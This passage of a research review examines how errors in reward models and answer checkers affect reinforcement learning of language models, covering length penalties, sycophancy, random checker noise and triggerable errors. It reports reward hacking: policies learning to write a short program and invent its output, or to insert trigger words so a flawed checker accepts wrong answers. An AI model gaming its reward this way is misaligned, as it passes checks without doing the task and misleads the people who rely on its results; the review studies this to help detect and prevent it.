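Multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Without the penalty, training left confidence and open-ended accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the damage. The experiment doesn't establish how the penalty did this. The reward model may have scored confident answers higher, or the policy may have shortened its answers by leaving out caveats and reasoning.

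A length penalty could affect sycophancy in the same way, by favoring responses that endorse the user. In 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a conflict, those that endorsed the person were about 125 characters shorter on average. In the training experiment, however, the rate at which the policy gave in to users did not change significantly.

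Published corrections can also look more successful than they are. One method adjusts rewards for length after training. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, it reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 in absolute value. That figure pools responses to different prompts, whereas best-of-n compares only responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, four of the five corrected reward models tended to give higher rewards to shorter responses, and for three of those four the correlation with length was stronger than before the correction. On the math problems in GSM8K, best-of-n accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points for one reward model.

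*Reward Bias Substitution* proves that tests on a fixed set of responses cannot rule out such problems, even if the true quality of every response is known. The proof applies the same correction to the same reward with four different starting policies. The test scores are identical in all four cases, but after optimization the correction improves quality for two policies and reduces it for the other two. The outcome depends on correlations in each policy's own responses, which may differ from those in the test set.

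Developers therefore have to optimize a policy against the reward both with and without the correction and compare the results. The paper recommends tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy as well as quality. None of the 30 published works it surveys did all of this, though 12 measured an improvement in the optimized policy. Even a full comparison covers only the features someone thought to track. It also compares only their averages, so it would miss a policy that became much more sycophantic on some topics and less sycophantic on others by the same amount.

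## Injected checker errors in reinforcement learning

Researchers rarely know exactly which labels from human raters or language-model judges are wrong, or why. Reinforcement learning on math and code allows a more controlled test because the reward comes from a program instead of a learned model. This program, called a checker or verifier, compares the final answer with an answer key or runs the code on a set of tests. In the simplest case, it returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Experimenters can start with a checker that is almost always right, add errors of a chosen kind, and track the model's true accuracy throughout training.

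*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of naturally occurring checker errors. Rules that compare answers err mostly by rejecting correct ones, often because of an unexpected format, while incomplete tests accept faulty programs. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. The survey concludes that the structure of an error matters more than its rate.

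### How random errors scale the signal

A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), draws a group of responses to each question and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every response in the group gets the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that question.

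Let a be the false-positive rate, the probability that the checker accepts a wrong response, and b the false-negative rate, the probability that it rejects a correct one. Errors are random if these probabilities don't depend on anything else about the question or the response. A correct response then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. If a share s of the responses is correct, the average reward is

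s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a = a + (1 − a − b)s.

Subtracting this average leaves

correct responses: (1 − a − b)(1 − s)

wrong responses: −(1 − a − b)s.

With a perfect checker, the two values are 1 − s and −s. Random errors therefore multiply both by 1 − a − b, known as Youden's index. If both error rates equal ε, the index is 1 − 2ε. Random flips shrink a preference rate's distance from one half by the same factor.

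Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the advantage gap between correct and wrong responses. Suppose 10% of responses are correct and both error rates are 20%. The index is 0.6, so the gap would fall to 60% of its original size if the standard deviation stayed the same. But the false positives raise the standard deviation from 0.30 to 0.44, so the gap falls to 41%.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the sign of the index determines whether the policy improves or gets worse. They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, which started at about 12.8% accuracy, on Python problems:

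| False positives | False negatives | Index | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

At an index of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives, which the standard deviation of the rewards can explain. When most responses are wrong, accepting 70% of the wrong ones makes rewards vary more than rejecting 70% of the correct ones does, so the advantages shrink more. In large groups, the formula predicts that false negatives do more harm once accuracy passes 50%.

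Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors with a positive index change the speed of learning but not the final accuracy. The experiment doesn't settle this, because every noisy run finished below the clean one and training stopped after two passes through the data. Their theory also makes an exception for training with a KL penalty, which RLHF normally includes. Errors weaken the learning signal, so the penalty's pull toward the starting policy balances it at a lower accuracy.

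### Wrong rewards on 40% of questions

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, flipped rewards for whole questions, so that every correct response to a selected question earned 0 and every wrong response earned 1. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 math problems and tested it on the MATH-500 benchmark, where its accuracy started at about 5%. With 40% of questions flipped, accuracy peaked at 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without noise. At 50%, where the index is zero, training failed.

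Other models may be less tolerant. Gupta and Joshi point out that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions were flipped, although an index of 0.4 predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute this to weaker reasoning ability, since Llama also did poorly with correct rewards. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, so there is little evidence about other models.

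Qwen's 72% accuracy is also weak evidence that it learned much mathematics from the noisy rewards. In another run, Lv and colleagues rewarded phrases such as "first, I need to" without checking any answers. Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then fell as the responses became too long to finish. Most of the rise from 5% therefore seems to come from bringing out abilities the model already had, which takes much less information than learning new ones.

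Memorization is another possible explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) examined Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a related model that improves on MATH-500 even when the rewards are unrelated to correctness. It attributes these gains mainly to benchmark problems in the model's training data. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

### Whole groups and single responses

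Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared errors that coincide at different levels. They trained models on 374 Python problems with three tests each, and the reward was mainly the share of tests passed. Each kind of error inverted 10% of test results overall. These are the best scores on 90 other problems:

| What a single error inverts | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
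|---|---|---|
| Nothing (correct rewards) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| Every test result for every response to a question | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's result for every response | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| Every test result for one response | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test's result for one response | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Errors that covered a whole group of responses did less harm than errors in single responses. When the whole group flips, each reward r becomes 1 − r and the mean m becomes 1 − m. The difference from the mean changes from r − m to m − r, while the standard deviation stays the same. Every advantage keeps its size and reverses its sign. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

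(1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A.

At 10%, the average update keeps its direction and 80% of its size.

Flipping responses individually also changes the standard deviation and the order within the group. Suppose one of eight responses is correct, which gives it an advantage of 2.65. With 10% of groups flipped, its average advantage is 2.12. With 10% of responses flipped individually, it is about 1.86.

The difference is greater if all eight responses are wrong. A whole-group flip then has no effect because the rewards remain equal. Single flips reward at least one wrong response 57% of the time, and if only one is rewarded, its advantage is also 2.65. These updates have no consistent direction, but they add noise. *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (2025) also describes how a single wrong reward can dominate a group, and reweights the advantages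 to limit this effect.

The evidence for the difference is still limited, since most of these comparisons use one or two training runs per setting. Lv and colleagues expected the opposite, arguing that flipping single responses would only slow convergence, but they didn't report an experiment on it. Their algorithm also estimates expected reward with a second network instead of normalizing within a group, so the explanation above would not apply to their training.

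Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a question came up, so errors on one question could average out when it was repeated. Mistakes in an answer key cannot average out this way because they are the same each time. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, replacing reference answers with the model's own wrong answers lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and 9.8 points when all of them were.

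Correlated errors are not always worse than independent ones. A panel of judges can't outvote an error its members share, but in Plesner and colleagues' experiment, one checker misjudges all the responses to the same question. This reverses the comparison between those responses, and other questions can outweigh the reversal. Errors are much more dangerous when they coincide on responses that share a property, because the policy can then learn to produce that property on every question.

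### Errors that a policy can trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this directly. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a checker that was correct except for one added rule. These are the accuracies on new sums after training:

| Added error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
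| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common math format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Qwen's accuracy was 20.6% before training, so the "python" rule destroyed ability that the model already had. The model learned to write a short program and then invent its output, giving −33.05 in one case where the answer was 79.637. Under the "Certainly" rule, it began with that word and then solved the problem, mostly correctly. But once every response contains the word, the checker accepts everything, so the false-positive rate is 100%, Youden's index is zero, and learning stalls.

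False negatives were easier to overcome because the policy could learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and its accuracy then improved. OLMo added repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misidentify the language.

The error rate at the start of training predicted the outcome poorly. OLMo did worse when the checker accepted wrong answers on only one side of the true value than when it accepted them on both sides, even though the one-sided rule initially accepted fewer. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided rule systematically pushed the model toward overestimates or underestimates. A trigger can also be harmless because the policy never produces it. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, and its accuracy stayed close to that of the clean run.

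### Advantage and initial frequency

To explain why triggers differ, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage. They calculate every response's advantage from correct rewards and average it over the responses that contain the trigger. The result is positive if those responses tend to be better than others to the same question. They then trained OLMo3-7B with 51 different three-word phrases as triggers. Four of them illustrate the pattern:

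| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

Phrases that accompany good answers became more frequent and stalled training, whether they were common or rare at first. Phrases that accompany bad answers caused collapse if they were common. With "reason step by", for example, the model repeated its instructions instead of answering. Rarer phrases of this kind tended to disappear, and training then went almost as well as with a correct checker.

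Gupta and Joshi summarize the rule as conditional advantage times initial frequency. Because advantages average to zero within a group, this product is the covariance between using the phrase and the true advantage. By the covariance theorem used earlier for sycophancy, its sign shows whether correct rewards alone would initially make the phrase more common. But the product is only a rough guide to the damage. It is −0.008 for "let me verify" and −0.017 for "reason step by", yet one run succeeded and the other collapsed. Egashira and colleagues themselves treat the two factors separately.

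The rule also doesn't account for how often a trigger works. When the checker accepted only half of the wrong responses containing "python", the policy did not exploit the error, and training was only slightly slower than with correct rewards. When it accepted 80% of them, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. Gupta and Joshi attribute the result at 50% to a low conditional advantage, but that advantage is calculated from correct rewards and doesn't depend on how often the checker errs.

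Comparing how often each kind of response is rewarded explains this better. If responses with invented program output are almost always wrong, they are rewarded only as often as the trigger works, while ordinary responses are rewarded as often as they are correct. A trigger that works half the time therefore yields more reward than ordinary responses when their accuracy is 20%, but less once their accuracy passes 50%. A trigger that always works yields at least as much reward as ordinary responses at any accuracy.

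"Certainly" is different because using the word reduces accuracy little or not at all, so the policy can gain from it even if the trigger works only half the time. But when all responses contain the word, the checker accepts a random half of the wrong responses, so the index is 0.5 and learning can continue. This fits the experiment, in which training with "Certainly" improved as the trigger became less reliable.

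Occasionally using a correct checker also helped. With correct rewards on one training step in ten, a run that otherwise stalled was only delayed. Preventing collapse required correct rewards on every second step. In most cases, the policy kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

Egashira and colleagues found the same pattern across three random seeds and in a model with 32 billion parameters, but they studied only one arithmetic task with hand-made errors. Natural errors can be harder to exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which incomplete tests for Python programs inflated the training reward but did not affect accuracy on new problems, and the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps.

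### Error rates that change during training

Random errors occur at the same rates throughout training, but the rates of errors that depend on the response change as the policy changes. Egashira and colleagues trained a policy with a checker that accepted approximate answers, and the checker's false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. Testing the checker on the starting policy's responses would not have revealed this increase.

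Whether ordinary checkers drift in this way is less certain. Gupta and Joshi's survey cites a study in which a language model judging answers without a reference rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. That study compared fixed models and did not train a policy, and Gupta and Joshi treat such drift as a hypothesis for checkers that have reference answers.

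Plesner and colleagues also replaced the program that runs the tests with a language model that predicts their results. When this judge had 4 billion parameters, its reward kept rising while the policy's score on real tests peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.871. They did only one run per judge, so the comparison doesn't show which property of the judges caused the difference.

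In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a language model calibrated with about a hundred labels estimated the probability that an answer was correct, and its estimates stayed accurate while the policy trained on them. The policy's accuracy on MATH500 rose by 4.65 points, as much as when it trained with the answer key. The calibration did not hold on problems that the policy mostly failed.

Researchers can't tell from the training record alone whether a checker has drifted. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that if the checker is the only source of information about correctness, even a complete record of responses, rewards and policy parameters is not enough to identify the wrongly rewarded responses. Afrin and Shihab proved a similar limit for judges' scores.

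### What carries over to learned reward models

The scaling result applies to a learned reward model if the model accepts or rejects responses and its errors depend only on whether a response is correct. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimated the error rates of two reward models for math. One accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones, while the other accepted 21.6% of wrong answers and rejected 32.4% of correct ones. Correcting the updates with the first model's estimated rates raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B on the math benchmark GSM8K from 52.5% to 59.2%. According to Gupta and Joshi, researchers have not tested such corrections against false positives that the policy can trigger.

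The tolerance of random errors carries over less well to learned reward models. A checker with random errors can accept a response once and reject it the next time, so its errors average out during training. A trained reward model's errors are fixed, even if they came from random label flips. Lv and colleagues did find some tolerance when they trained policies on open-ended requests with learned reward models. Training with an 85% accurate reward model produced only slightly better responses than training with a 75% accurate one, a net win rate of 4 percentage points, but its lead over a 65% accurate model was 25 points. The least accurate model's scores also varied less, so accuracy may not be the only cause of the larger gap.

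A trigger's side effects should matter in other settings too. Rewarding answers that opened with "Certainly" left the arithmetic mostly intact, while rewarding code led the model to invent results instead of doing the arithmetic. Similarly, a model can learn friendlier wording without changing the content of its answers, but learning to agree with false beliefs has to change that content.

A learned score may also have no upper limit, so a reward model that favors length can keep encouraging longer answers, as in the earlier example of extra words. The reward for "Certainly" could not exceed 1, so it stopped changing the policy once every response contained the word.
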